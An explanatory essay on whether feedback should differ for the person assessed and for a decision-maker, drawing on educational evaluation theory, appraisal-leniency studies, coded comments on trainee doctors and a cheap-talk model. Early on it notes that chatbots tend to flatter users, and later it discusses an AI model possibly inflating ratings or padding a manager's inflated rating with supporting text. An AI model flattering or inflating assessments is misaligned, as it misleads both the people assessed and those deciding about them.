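# Whether AI feedback should differ by who will see and use it

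## Feedback for learning and assessment for decisions

AI systems assess people's work for two kinds of reader: the person who did the work and wants to do it better, and someone who has power over that person. For example, a student applying to university might paste a 600-word essay about two summers in a volunteer bicycle workshop into a chatbot and ask how to improve it. Some weeks later, an admissions officer might paste the same text into the same chatbot and ask whether to admit the student. The student is the subject, meaning the person whose work the AI assesses. The officer is a decision-maker, meaning someone who uses an assessment to decide something that affects the subject.

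Most people would expect the two answers to differ somewhat, since the officer doesn't need advice on rewriting the last paragraph. But if the chatbot calls the essay "very strong" to the student and "weak" to the officer, one of them gets a false impression of the essay, unless the two words refer to different standards. The worry is realistic because managers' ratings of staff shift with the purpose of the rating, and chatbots tend to flatter their users. Educators were arguing about a version of this problem sixty years ago, and the vocabulary for it comes from them.

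### Where the distinction came from

In the 1960s, American educators were spending large sums of public money on new school curricula, and someone had to evaluate the new courses. The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued in 1963 that evaluation helps education more while a course can still be changed than after it is on the market. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in a 1967 essay that named the first use formative evaluation and the second summative evaluation.

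Scriven, in *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972), the German version of that essay, separates the goal of evaluation from its roles. The goal is always to answer questions about merit: how well something works, whether it works better than the alternative, and whether it justifies its cost. The method is essentially the same for a coffee machine, the plans of a house or a curriculum, but the roles differ. In formative evaluation, the people developing a course ask, for instance, whether it takes too much teaching time. They use the results to improve the course, and the results stay inside their institution. In summative evaluation, school officials want to know whether the finished course is enough of an improvement on its rivals to justify buying it, and the results go to people outside the institution.

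Scriven thought his colleagues were overemphasizing evaluation's constructive role to calm teachers' fear of it, and neglecting its role in judging quality. He accepted that the fear was real but did not think it justified distorting results. His counterexample to Cronbach was a set of successful but racist primary-school books from the late 1950s, which only a negative summative evaluation drove out of schools.

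Two years after Scriven's essay, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom extended the terms from programmes to pupils. According to Bennett's *Formative assessment* (2011), Bloom wanted formative evaluation to provide "feedback and correctives at each stage in the teaching-learning process", and summative evaluation to judge what a learner had achieved by the end of a course. This made the distinction more important, because evaluation can affect a pupil's feelings and career.

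Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, trace a confusion about the word "formative" to a 1971 handbook in which Bloom and two co-authors applied it to short tests within a unit of teaching. Readers came to think of the tests themselves as formative or summative, and test companies relabelled their products accordingly. Bennett describes a split that followed, in which publishers tend to use the term for an instrument that yields a score, while many educators use it for a process in which teachers adapt their teaching to what they find. He thinks both views are too simple, because effective assessment needs both a suitable test and a good process.

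In 1996, Dylan Wiliam and Paul Black, two researchers on educational assessment, proposed defining formative and summative assessment by function. An assessment serves a formative function when people interpret the evidence it produces and act on it in a way that improves performance. Summative functions put consistency first, so that a grade means the same thing for different pupils in different settings. On this account, a test's content does not determine whether it is formative or summative. A teacher may set an end-of-course test to award grades, discover that half the class has not understood the material, and use the answers to plan remedial lessons.

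Clinton and Hattie also say that the same opinion can be formative for one person and summative for another. They extend an example from the evaluator Robert Stake, who said that tasting soup is formative when the cook does it and summative when the guests do. They add a Michelin inspector, whose opinion is summative for the guide's readers and formative for the chef.

An AI therefore cannot tell from the bicycle essay how its feedback will be used. It has to rely on the request, and even that may not be enough, because the use can change after the feedback is written. Scriven later gave an example, quoted by Clinton and Hattie, in which time has run out for a budget decision and the decision-maker has only an evaluation meant for the programme's own staff. The student's feedback could likewise reach a teacher who is writing a reference.

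### The judgement and the report

An assessor's judgement and its report are easy to confuse. The judgement is what the assessor concludes from the evidence, including how sure it is, and the report is what it then tells a particular reader.

Suppose the AI judges that the bicycle essay has a vivid opening scene and nearly faultless grammar, but that its last paragraph repeats the first. It also estimates a 40 per cent chance that the student's claim that the workshop halved bicycle theft in the town is made up. It thinks the essay falls a little below those of the applicants this university usually admits, though it is only moderately sure of that. These conclusions are all part of the AI's judgement, which it has not yet shared with anyone.

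Between the student's answer and the officer's, five things can vary:

- the judgement itself
- the threshold, meaning how probable a fault must be before the assessor reports it
- the choice of points
- the wording
- whether there is a score

A change in the judgement is the most serious of these and the easiest to misdiagnose. Taras (2008), in *Summative and formative assessment*, draws on Scriven's point that the purpose of an assessment influences its criteria, goals and standards but not the process of judging. So the AI may tell the student that the essay is much better than the previous draft and tell the officer that it falls below the usual intake. Both statements can be true because they answer different questions by different standards. The judgement has changed only if the AI gives a different answer to the same question by the same standard. A change that favours the person assessed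 and is not explained by the evidence is leniency.

Lenient feedback can harm a learner even when no decision depends on it, because people use formative judgements to correct their work, and a wrong one misdirects them. A student who is told that a weak ending is fine will spend the evening revising the opening instead. Clinton and Hattie list the idea that formative evaluation may be more casual than summative evaluation among the fallacies Scriven attacked.

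The threshold for mentioning a fault can change even when the judgement of how likely the fault is to be real does not, because the threshold depends on the benefit and harm of mentioning it. If p is the probability that a fault is real, B is the benefit of mentioning a real fault, and C is the harm of mentioning one that does not exist, then mentioning it does more good than harm, on average, when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C / (B + C).

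For the student, a false alarm about the theft figure means ten minutes checking the town's crime statistics, whereas an invented figure left in the essay could get the application rejected. If B is nine times C, the threshold is one in ten. If the feedback goes to the officer, an honest applicant may lose a place because of a false alarm. If C is three times B, the threshold is three in four. An AI that put the chance of fabrication at 40 per cent would therefore raise the matter with the student but not with the officer, though its estimate is the same in both cases. These weights are illustrative, and a university that cared more about catching fabrication would have a lower threshold. The AI could also give the officer the 40 per cent figure and let the officer decide what to do, which works if the officer does not read "40 per cent" as "probably a liar".

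The choice of points and the wording should differ because the student wants to know what to do about the last paragraph, while the officer wants to know how the essay compares with others. Whether the student should see a score is more contentious. Clinton and Hattie also reject the common assumption among teachers that feedback for learning consists of comments and that grades belong to decisions. Comments can be vacuous or demeaning, and Scriven held that an overall grade on an essay is often more dependable than separate marks against a rubric and gives the writer more useful information. Leaving out the score for the student may still be wise, but that choice needs its own justification.

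An outsider sees only what the AI reports, not the judgement behind it. If the AI scores the essay 7 out of 10 for the student and 5 for the officer, on the same scale, the two numbers alone do not show whether it weighed the essay differently or weighed it identically and reported one score that differed from its judgement. The same problem arises with human assessors, though a colleague can at least ask them about it.

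### Lying, misleading, withholding and tact

Four familiar words become fairly exact once we distinguish an assessor's judgement from what the assessor reports. Each describes how the judgement relates to what the assessor tells the reader, or to what the reader then believes. Using them doesn't require a view on whether a language model intends anything, which is disputed.

Lying is stating as true something one believes is false. An AI does this if it concludes that a student's last paragraph repeats the first but tells the student that the ending adds something new.

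An AI can mislead by saying only true things, if they will predictably leave the reader with a belief that contradicts its judgement. For example, the officer asks how strong the essay is, and the AI replies that the opening is vivid and the grammar nearly faultless. Both remarks are accurate, but the officer will conclude that the essay is strong, even though the AI did not judge it to be.

Withholding means leaving part of the judgement out of the report. For example, the AI might notice two misplaced commas but not mention them while the student is still rewriting the essay's ending. Scriven describes a respectable precedent, in which the head of a curriculum project receives an evaluator's comments, passes on only the fundamental and serious criticism at first, and holds back the rest until the team is ready for a full revision. Every report leaves something out, so whether withholding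 is misleading depends on how the reader will interpret the omission. If the student is submitting the essay that evening, not mentioning the commas misleadingly implies that they are correct.

Tact is choosing words, order and timing to spare the reader's feelings while leaving the reader with an accurate belief. "Your last paragraph goes back over the first; could you use the space to say what the workshop changed for you?" is tactful. "You ran out of ideas" is not, and the student learns no more from it. A rough test is to ask the student afterwards what is wrong with the essay and how much it matters. If the answer is about right, the softening was tactful. If the student thinks the repetition is minor when the AI judged it the essay's main weakness, the softening misled the student. In a later piece that Clinton and Hattie quote, Scriven advised that formative evaluation may begin by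 being "mild-mannered" but must before long give project staff an early warning of the summative verdict.

### Three answers

One answer is to give every reader the same text. The best reason for doing so is that nobody has to trust the assessor about what it told somebody else. The student can see the remark about the theft figure and dispute it, and the officer knows that no franker version exists. A single text also avoids the problem in Scriven's budget example, where a report meant for one reader ends up in front of another.

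Phillips (2018), in *The Many Functions of Evaluation in Education*, reports that Cronbach believed an unelected evaluator in a democracy should not choose between the values of different groups, and should instead give everyone with a stake the information they need to take part in the decision. Scriven thought this evaded the evaluator's duty to say whether the thing being evaluated is good. For the admissions essay the problem is more practical, because feedback written for both readers will either burden the admissions officer with advice on paragraphs or give the student, in the middle of drafting, a ruling on admission that the student did not ask for.

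Another answer is for the AI to make one judgement of the essay and report it differently to each reader. The best reason for doing this is that the reader affects what is useful to say about the essay, but not what is true of it. This approach follows Scriven's distinction between the goal of evaluation and its roles, and it is how the Michelin inspector's one opinion serves both the chef and the diners. The AI may choose different points for the student and the officer, phrase them differently and give a score to only one reader, as long as neither is led to believe something that the judgement contradicts. The weakness is that neither reader can inspect the judgement, so someone else has to check that it stayed the same and that the difference in emphasis does not mislead.

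The remaining answer is to run separate assessments and keep them apart. The best reason to do this is that it lets learners show weakness safely. A student might type, "I don't actually know what I learned in that workshop. How do I write about it?" This is an excellent question for a tutor, but it would be damaging in an admissions file, so a student who suspects that the tutor reports to the admissions officer will not ask it.

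Scriven also wanted formative and summative evaluators to be different people where possible, for another reason. Evaluators who come to share a project's aims lose the independence needed to judge it, while those who stay aloof can be so critical that they endanger a productive team. Wiliam and Black suggest a milder separation, between gathering evidence and interpreting it, which they think can ease the tension between the formative and summative functions but never remove it. Two assessors could then read the same essay for different purposes, but both would still see the student's confession if it counted as part of the evidence.

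Separating feedback for learning from assessment for decisions also depends on teachers keeping the two apart and telling students which one a task is for. Taras surveyed 50 lecturers in the education department of an English university. Fifteen did not tell students when a task was formative, and 28 of the 49 who answered another question said formative assessment could be used for end-of-course grades.

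## Managers' ratings for pay and for development

Companies assess their staff for the same two purposes as schools do, and often use one form for both. A manager's rating can help decide an employee's pay, promotion or dismissal, which appraisal researchers call an administrative purpose. It can also help the employee work better, which they call a developmental purpose. Managers sometimes rate staff purely for research, for example to help psychologists check whether a hiring test picks out good workers. These research ratings have no consequences for the employee, which makes them a useful baseline.

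### Ratings rise when pay depends on them

In 1951 two researchers, Taylor and Wherry, predicted that managers would be more generous in administrative ratings than in other kinds. Over the following decades, roughly half the studies of the question agreed with them and half did not. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies with 57,775 people in all. Ratings for administrative purposes were on average about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or development. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If it is 0.6 points on a five-point scale, the shift is 0.2 points.)

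At least among human managers, then, ratings used to decide pay were more flattering than ratings used for development. This is the opposite of what people would expect if they assume that coaching is gentler than formal evaluation.

The figure of a third depends on how the gap is calculated. The average gap in the raw ratings was 0.25 standard deviations. Jawahar and Williams raised it to 0.32 to allow for unreliable ratings, because random error spreads ratings out and makes any gap look smaller in standard deviations. They also gave every study equal weight, because three very large studies supplied 92 per cent of the people and would have dominated the average. Weighting by size would have raised the raw gap to 0.40.

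The estimated true effect also varied widely across settings, from −0.46 to 1.11, so in some workplaces the ratings that decide pay are probably harsher than the others. The comparison group mixes research ratings with developmental ones, so the average effect doesn't cleanly measure the difference between ratings for pay and ratings for development.

The gap was widest where the ratings came closest to ordinary office life:

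| Larger gap | Standard deviations | Smaller gap | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field studies | 0.41 | Laboratory studies | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 | Student raters | 0.22 |
| Rating people observed in person | 0.41 | Rating people on video | −0.04 |
| Rating subordinates | 0.40 | Rating superiors | 0.09 |

These contrasts overlap. The 16 field studies and the 16 studies with in-person observation both total 56,714 people, so they are almost certainly the same studies. Only two studies used video. This makes it hard to tell which feature of real workplaces matters most, but the overall pattern fits Taylor and Wherry's idea that managers are lenient when a rating is "for keeps".

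The motives for inaccurate ratings that Jawahar and Williams collect from earlier work mostly concern the consequences of the rating. A manager may want to avoid an unpleasant conversation, get a subordinate a pay rise, or encourage someone who is doing badly. Some managers reward people they like, and some mark down a rebellious subordinate whose work is good. Managers have little reason to do any of this when the rating is confidential and for research. When it is for development, they have a reason to be accurate, since they want the employee to fix the right things.

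The pooled ratings can't show which motive managers had, or whether their judgements changed at all. Jawahar and Williams cite two earlier papers arguing that managers recognise poor performance well enough but don't rate it accurately. If that is right, managers inflate the ratings they report without changing their judgement, and a manager who thinks an employee's work is worth a 3 but writes 4 is stating something false. The manager might reply that everyone in the company knows a 4 means "ordinary". This is a reasonable defence where it is true, and a review that Jawahar and Williams quote found that American companies normally rate employees at the top end of the scale. But a new employee, or a manager in another department choosing whom to promote, may not know what a 4 means.

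It may also be that the higher ratings are the accurate ones and that managers are careless or harsh when nothing depends on their answers. One way to check is to see which ratings agree better with independent evidence about the same people. In one earlier meta-analysis, job interview scores correlated 0.47 with later research ratings and 0.36 with administrative ones, which suggests that the research ratings were more accurate. Another, on intelligence tests, had the opposite result (0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones), though the administrative figure came from only ten small studies.

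### Who gets the bonus

Suppose a company of 1,000 people sets its bonus threshold at one standard deviation above the average of honest, normally distributed ratings. About 159 people, or 16 per cent, would get a bonus. Now suppose managers add a third of a standard deviation to everyone's rating because bonuses depend on the ratings. The threshold is then two-thirds of a standard deviation above the new average, so about 252 people, or 25 per cent, qualify. The company pays 93 more bonuses even though performance has not improved.

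A bonus line applies to raw ratings, so this calculation shouldn't correct for unreliability. The average raw gap of 0.25 would give a share of 23 per cent. But the raw gap was 0.32 in the field studies alone, so 25 per cent is a reasonable figure for real workplaces.

If every manager is equally lenient, the ranking of employees does not change. A company that gives bonuses to its top 159 people, rather than to everyone above a fixed rating, will choose the same people as it would with honest ratings. The inflation may still give employees too high an opinion of their work.

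Uneven leniency shifts bonuses toward the departments whose managers inflate their ratings. Suppose the company has two departments of 500 equally good staff, and only one department's managers inflate. If the company still pays 159 bonuses, about 99 go to the lenient department and 60 to the honest one. Had all the managers rated honestly, each department would have received about 79. Roughly twenty people in the honest department therefore lose a bonus because their managers rated them honestly. Those managers will notice, and they will have a good reason to inflate their own ratings the next year.

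Leniency can also be uneven within a team. *A Field-Study of Performance-Appraisal Purpose* (Harris et al., 1995) compared two ratings of the same 223 employees, one that their employer had used for personnel decisions and one that researchers had collected for a study. The administrative ratings were again more lenient, and only they were related to how long the employee had worked there. If a manager adds 0.5 points for a veteran whose work merits 3.7 and 0.2 points for a newcomer whose work merits 3.9, the veteran gets the higher rating, 4.2 to 4.1.

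The correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, which Harris et al. describe as relatively high. If the ratings were normally distributed, two employees picked at random would be in the same order in both rankings about seven times in ten. The difference in purpose can't explain all the reversals, because ratings are noisy even when the purpose stays the same. The link with seniority is better evidence that managers were more lenient with some employees than with others, unless the company openly meant to reward long service. In that case, the managers were using a different standard rather than applying the same one unevenly.

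### When the purpose should change the rating

Some differences between ratings for pay and ratings for development are easier to defend. In *Understanding Performance Ratings*, Reb and Greguras (2010) gave 141 managers 26 weekly sales figures for each of 18 invented salespeople. The salespeople differed in their average sales, whether their sales were rising or falling, and how much they fluctuated from week to week. Some managers read that their ratings would inform decisions such as pay rises, promotions and dismissals, and others read that the ratings would provide feedback for development. All of them rated overall performance on a scale from −100 to 100.

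Average sales mattered more in the administrative ratings, where salespeople with high and low averages were rated 88 points apart, compared with 75 in the developmental ratings. The sales trend mattered more in the developmental ratings, where improving and deteriorating salespeople were rated 65 points apart, compared with 51 in the administrative ratings. Managers rating for development also rated erratic salespeople about 5 points lower, while erratic sales had little effect on the administrative ratings.

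These differences are modest, and neither group was more generous overall, with both giving average ratings about one point above the middle of the scale. This fits the small gap that Jawahar and Williams found in laboratory studies, because the salesperson was invented and no one would have to face them after refusing a raise.

Suppose two salespeople sold the same amount over the six months, but one started badly and improved steadily while the other started well and declined. If the bonus rewards sales over those six months, they should get the same amount. But a manager who wants to help them should tell them different things, because the first has learned something and the second may be in trouble. In an earlier experiment by Reb and Greguras, 54 students took rising sales as a sign of both effort and ability, which helps explain why a coach would care about the trend.

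Both groups of managers answered the same question about overall performance, so an employee who sees only a single number can't tell whether it mostly reflects their average sales over the six months or the trend. The improving salesperson may reasonably expect a better bonus than the company plans to give. Reporting the average and the trend separately would solve this. The bonus could then depend on the average and the coaching on the trend, and the employee could see both figures.

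### Separating coaching from pay

The best-known case for keeping the two purposes apart came from General Electric, where the psychologist Herbert Meyer directed personnel research for twenty years. Head office insisted that every department run formal appraisals, at least for salaried staff. In his *Autobiographical Sketch*, Meyer recalls his team's puzzlement that the programmes often did more harm than good to motivation and satisfaction. Supervisors were much more likely to provoke a bad reaction if they conscientiously followed the instructions to distinguish between employees and point out what they needed to improve than if they went through the motions and perhaps rated everyone very high. This helps explain the leniency in the pooled studies, because managers who rated honestly could expect a bad reaction.

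Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French published the research in a 1965 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Split Roles in Performance Appraisal". According to Smith and Rutigliano's summary in *Scrap Your Performance Appraisal System*, the researchers deliberately chose a site where appraisal was at its best, with intensive training for managers and criteria based on job responsibilities. Managers made slightly more positive comments than negative ones. But the praise tended to be general and the criticism specific, and employees treated the praise as a way to soften the criticism that would follow. The more criticism employees heard, the more their performance fell afterwards.

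Smith and Rutigliano, who want companies to abolish annual appraisals, conclude that pointing out weaknesses doesn't help people improve. That conclusion is too strong, because managers may have most heavily criticised people whose work was already getting worse and might have kept getting worse anyway.

The timing is a more convincing explanation of why employees reacted so badly to the criticism. The company held appraisals around the time of salary adjustments, and employees suspected that their managers were picking faults to justify a small raise. Employees in this position have reason to dispute criticism and avoid admitting weaknesses. *Whither Performance Appraisal*, an article on the same problem from about two decades later, describes the manager's roles as counsellor and judge as inherently incompatible. Meyer's team had more success with frequent meetings at which manager and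 employee set short-term goals and reviewed progress. In the experiment reported in *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals* (Stephan and Dorfman, 1989), administrative feedback made people more accurate but no faster, while developmental feedback improved only their speed.

One objection is that employees want to talk about pay. For a later study commissioned by General Electric, *An Appraisal of Performance Appraisal*, Resnick and Mohrman (1981) collected over 2,000 questionnaires from managers and their subordinates at nine sites. About 87 per cent of subordinates wanted at least some discussion of pay decisions during the appraisal. When asked what they liked least about appraisals, subordinates most often said that appraisals had no connection with salary.

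Another objection to separate meetings is that employees will spend the one about performance waiting for the news about pay. Gerry Ledford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, makes this argument in a report by HR Dive. He recommends a single conversation in which the manager explains, with a dollar figure, how performance affected pay. Resnick and Mohrman cite tentative findings by their colleagues Bruce Prince and Edward Lawler that also support combining the subjects. Having to discuss a raise can force a manager to be more specific, and the employee learns from the size of the raise what the company values.

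Resnick and Mohrman recommended separate meetings for appraisal, pay and career plans, with managers explaining how the three are connected. Managers would discuss pay in the appraisal without letting it dominate, then explain in a later meeting how the appraisal had affected the raise. This seems better than either extreme, because it gives employees a meeting mainly about their work while acknowledging that their work affects their pay.

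Their survey also shows that managers cannot rely much on their own sense of having been clear. While 76 per cent of the managers thought they had given the subordinate information that would allow specific improvements, only 40 per cent of the subordinates agreed. Some subordinates may have understood the criticism and rejected it, but a manager who softens a message should not assume that it was understood.

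Separating development reviews from pay reviews does less to reduce leniency, because it protects the coaching conversation, while the inflated ratings are the ones that decide pay. It may make the contradiction more obvious if an employee hears frank criticism from a manager in March and gets "exceeds expectations" from the same manager in December.

### AI-drafted reviews and AI coaches

Most of the motives for leniency that Jawahar and Williams list don't apply directly to an AI model that drafts a performance review, because it doesn't have to face the employee afterward. They still apply to the manager who gives the model the notes and the rating. If the manager inflates a rating to 4 and asks for three paragraphs to go with it, a cooperative model will probably fill them with reasons for a 4, making the rating look better supported.

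The studies of human managers can't show whether a model that chooses the rating itself will be lenient, but a company could test this with Reb and Greguras's method. It would give the model the same employee records twice, changing only the sentence about what the rating is for. A rise in the average would suggest leniency, and a change in the ranking would show whether some employees gained more than others. The company should also check whether the model had given more weight to the trend, which might be justified.

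A company might find that its model rates employees more accurately when told that the ratings are only for research. It might then be tempted to tell the model this every time and use the ratings for pay. Jawahar and Williams considered this trick for human managers and called it at best a one-time solution and at worst dishonest. With a model, the trick might keep working indefinitely, but it would also deceive any employees who had contributed frank self-assessments on the understanding that they were for research.

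With an AI coach, it matters who can read the conversation. An employee who types, "I've been avoiding the new billing system because I don't understand it", takes the same risk as the student who confides in a tutor. If the manager can read the message, the coach is in practice part of the appraisal. Even if managers see only a summary of the whole team's conversations, in a team of four it may be obvious who is struggling with the billing system. And if the company keeps the transcript, it could be used in next year's redundancy decisions even if nobody reads it today.

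Employees therefore need to know before they type who has access to the record, how long the company keeps it and whether anyone may use it to decide pay or dismissal. Even with the paper appraisals that Resnick and Mohrman studied, 56 per cent of subordinates thought that many people in their organisation did not clearly understand how the company used the results.

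## Written comments on trainee doctors, read by trainee and board

General Electric could hold separate meetings for coaching and pay, but in hospitals a single paragraph often has to serve for both coaching and assessment. A trainee doctor works on a ward for a few weeks under a senior doctor, who then fills in a form with scores and a written comment. The trainee reads the comment to find out what to improve. A board of senior doctors, called a competency committee in North America, reads it with the trainee's other forms to decide whether the trainee is ready to progress. According to *What/Why/When/Where/How Framework and Faculty Development Workshop*, a training course for supervisors, most boards use several kinds of evidence but value these comments most.

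A supervisor who thinks a trainee is weak therefore has to tell the trainee and the board in the same comment. The supervisor may write something like "Good resident with a solid knowledge base. Met expectations." A stranger would read this as modest praise, but an experienced doctor may well read it as a warning.

### How supervisors soften criticism

Shiphra Ginsburg, a doctor and education researcher in Toronto, has led much of the research on this wording. In *Hedging to save face* (2015), Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues analysed 637 comment boxes from forms on first-year internal medicine residents (trainee doctors), comparing those with the lowest scores to those with the highest. They drew on a linguistic theory of politeness, which holds that people use indirect language to protect their own and others' public image. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or the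 writer's commitment to it, such as "a little below average" or "as far as I have been able to observe".

| Wording | Example | Lowest-rated residents | Highest-rated residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hedge | "fairly independently" | 94% | 71% |
| Hedge that casts doubt on the writer's own view | "I think" | 67% | 44% |
| Hedge that attributes the view to others | "no weaknesses were identified" | 39% | 23% |
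| Code word for "below average" | "good", "solid" | 41% | 15% |
| Compliment | "a real pleasure to work with" | 27% | 53% |
| Emphatic praise | "superstar" | 2% | about a third |

A hedge on its own is weak evidence, because supervisors hedge about nearly everyone. Hedges are only 1.3 times as common in comments on the weakest residents as in comments on the strongest, while code words such as "good" are 2.7 times as common. Emphatic praise is roughly sixteen times as common in comments on the strongest residents as in comments on the weakest. A board member can therefore learn a lot if no word like "superstar" appears in a whole year's forms. These ratios compare the weakest residents with the strongest, so they would be smaller for residents nearer the middle.

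Some hedges honestly convey how uncertain a judgement is, as when a supervisor tells the board that they worked with a resident for only two weeks. Calling below-average knowledge "good" doesn't express uncertainty. The researchers worked from anonymous forms, so they couldn't ask the writers whether a hedge was meant to convey uncertainty.

Supervisors also have reasons to protect themselves. Residents rate their teachers, and those ratings can affect a supervisor's promotion and pay. A supervisor may also turn out to be the only one who thought a resident was weak, which is less embarrassing if the criticism was hedged.

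Training supervisors to write better comments can make the problem worse. Courses tell them to be supportive and to balance strengths with weaknesses, which is sensible when only the trainee will read the comment. But other doctors often take a balanced comment as a sign of poor performance, so a supervisor who adds one suggestion for improvement to a good report may alarm the board.

### Who can read the code

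In *Reading between the lines* (2015), Ginsburg, Regehr and colleagues gave 24 experienced doctors the comments on a group of residents and asked them to sort the residents into categories based only on those comments. In interviews afterwards, the doctors said they scanned for "flags" and considered how specific and consistent the comments were, how much the supervisor had written, and who the supervisor was. They seemed to share an understanding of a "hidden code".

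Many trainees know this code. In *Cracking the code* (2017), Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues asked 12 second-year residents to rank 48 first-year residents from an earlier year, again from the comments alone. Their rankings correlated 0.90 with those of senior doctors.

The board still has an advantage because it has several readers. Four residents ranked each first-year, and their combined ranking had a reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for a single resident, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency). A board whose members form their views independently will therefore interpret the coded comments more reliably than one trainee can, even if no member is a better reader than the trainee. The trainee is also a year less experienced than the residents in the study and gets the comments one rotation at a time.

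Suppose a supervisor judges a trainee's knowledge to be below average and writes "good knowledge base". If the trainee and the board both know that "good" is code for below average, both understand the judgment and the gentler word is merely tactful. If only the board knows the code, the comment informs the board but leaves the trainee thinking all is well, even though the trainee is the person best placed to fix the problem and most likely to want to dispute the judgment.

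The usual defence is that the code lets trainees save face. *Numbers Encapsulate, Words Elaborate* (Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues, 2021) also mentions this motive. The defence works only if the supervisor has already explained the weakness in person, so that the trainee is spared just the blunt written version. If the trainee has heard nothing, the code doesn't save face, because the board knows about the weakness anyway.

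One way to tell tact from concealment is to imagine that the hospital prints a key on the form, explaining that "good" means below average. A supervisor who was only being courteous would have no reason to object. One who was relying on the trainee not to understand would have to find another word. (In practice, many supervisors would probably find another word anyway, and the key would soon be out of date.)

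The code can also mislead trainees who know about it. A resident who expects criticism to be phrased politely may read an ordinary hedge as a hint of something worse. Residents whose first language isn't English may find indirect wording especially hard to interpret. But blunt comments wouldn't clearly be better, since some research on computer tutoring suggests that students learn more from polite feedback than from direct feedback.

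### Failure to fail

Some supervisors don't give even a coded warning. Medical educators call this "failure to fail". *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) describes it as educators feeling unwilling or unprepared to report unsatisfactory performance. The paper discusses a study by Swails and colleagues in which junior staff were less likely than senior staff to give low evaluations, and low evaluations became rarer over 15 years. Part of the decline may have come from clearer goals and feedback halfway through a rotation, which could have helped more trainees succeed. That can't easily explain the gap between junior and senior staff, unless the two groups supervised different kinds of trainee.

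One likely cause is the MUM effect, the common tendency to keep quiet about bad news. In *Assessor grades and comments*, Scarff (2020) applies it to the gap between what supervisors privately think of trainees and what they record. For *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023) surveyed supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australasia about their discomfort when assessing.

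Trainees' expectations make honest marks harder to give. Many hospitals now use an entrustment scale, which records how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular task. A beginner needs close supervision, so should get a low mark. But one supervisor quoted in *The stigma of underperformance in assessment and remediation* said that most trainees are used to high marks and struggle with a lower one even when it is appropriate, so supervisors struggle to give it.

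The supervisors in *Perspectives and Experiences of Clinical Neurology Faculty Regarding the End-of-Rotation Assessment* might give students constructive criticism aloud but were less inclined to write it on the form. One said that for students hoping to become neurologists, "everyone's got to be above average". The trainee hears the criticism, but the board may never learn of it. As when managers inflate ratings used to set pay, the people assessed honestly may lose out, in this case students whose supervisors write that they met expectations.

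### When small assessments add up

Medical educators have tried to lower the stakes of each form by collecting many more. Supervisors make frequent "low-stakes" assessments, and the board considers them together. Irish training for general practitioners works this way, according to *How We Built Workplace Based Assessment-for-Learning in Irish GP Training*. Trainees ask for feedback as they work and briefly record each conversation in an app, along with a judgement of how much supervision they need. The entries collect on a dashboard, and committees use them, with other data, to make high-stakes decisions about progression.

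Trainees tend to treat every observation as a judgement unless a programme takes great care over the developmental purpose, according to earlier research cited in a 2021 article by Ginsburg and colleagues. In two Canadian studies, residents said that the number of required forms and their use in decisions had turned assessment into a box-ticking exercise and strained relations with supervisors. Some skipped the form to have a proper conversation. Other research describes trainees performing for the observer when they know someone is observing them, which leaves the supervisor with little useful to comment on.

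The trainees' caution is reasonable. If a trainee has 40 entries on a five-point scale, 39 fours and a single two, the average is 3.95, so the two barely lowers it. But experienced readers scan comments for warning signs, and the frank remark beside the two may be the only entry the board discusses. Each assessment has low stakes on average, but any one could be decisive, and the trainee can't know in advance which.

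Calling an assessment formative doesn't seem to change much for assessors either. Doctors in a controlled study by Tavares and colleagues watched videos of clinical exams and rated them in much the same way whether they were told the purpose was feedback or a decision, mainly because they regarded all assessments as summative. Purpose also made little difference to managers' ratings in laboratory studies, so the result may not carry over to a ward where the supervisor has to face the trainee the next day.

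Meanwhile, boards receive more written comments, but less candid ones. In *We need to destigmatize feedback*, Grover, a doctor who helped build a gastroenterology training programme, describes committees trying to interpret a dozen "sanitized" assessments at the end of the year. BJGP Life's *A note on educators' notes* complains that decision-makers in British general practice reinterpret colleagues' feedback without direct knowledge of the trainee or the clinic.

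Grover wants trainees to get some feedback that no board can ever see. The 2021 article suggests keeping some conversations off the record, or adding a separate coaching comment that the board can't read. But written comments sometimes reveal a struggling trainee earlier than scores do. If supervisors put their worries only where the board can't see them, the board may learn of the problem later, and the delay could affect patients.

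### One message for two readers

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a simple economic model of when two readers of the same message can believe "cheap talk", meaning claims that anyone can freely make and nobody can verify. In a hospital version of the model, a supervisor knows whether a trainee is poor or adequate. The board decides whether to let the trainee progress, and the trainee decides whether to seek extra training. Each wants to make the choice that fits the trainee's true ability, but the supervisor cares about both choices and may prefer that one reader be wrong.

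Suppose the trainee is poor. The supervisor gains 3 by convincing the board that the trainee is adequate, perhaps because this avoids an appeal. The supervisor loses 5 by convincing the trainee, who then doesn't improve, so the supervisor has to keep correcting the same mistakes. Suppose also that the supervisor never wants to call an adequate trainee poor.

The board can't believe a private comment in this case, because the supervisor would write "adequate" about a poor trainee as readily as about an adequate one. If the trainee reads the comment too, calling a poor trainee "adequate" would gain the supervisor 3 with the board but lose 5 with the trainee. The supervisor is then better off telling the truth, and both readers can rely on the comment. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline, since the trainee's presence keeps the supervisor honest with the board.

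The supervisor's loss from deceiving the trainee might be 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the trainee is about to leave the ward and someone else will have to deal with the mistakes. Lying in a shared comment would then bring a net gain of 1, so neither reader could trust the comment. The trainee could still trust a private one, because deceiving only the trainee would leave the supervisor worse off by 2. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the board's presence prevents communication that would have worked in private.

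| Who reads the comment | Supervisor's net gain from lying if deceiving the trainee costs 5 | Supervisor's net gain from lying if deceiving the trainee costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 3 (not credible) | 3 (not credible) |
| Trainee only | −5 (credible) | −2 (credible) |
| Both | −2 (credible) | 1 (not credible) |

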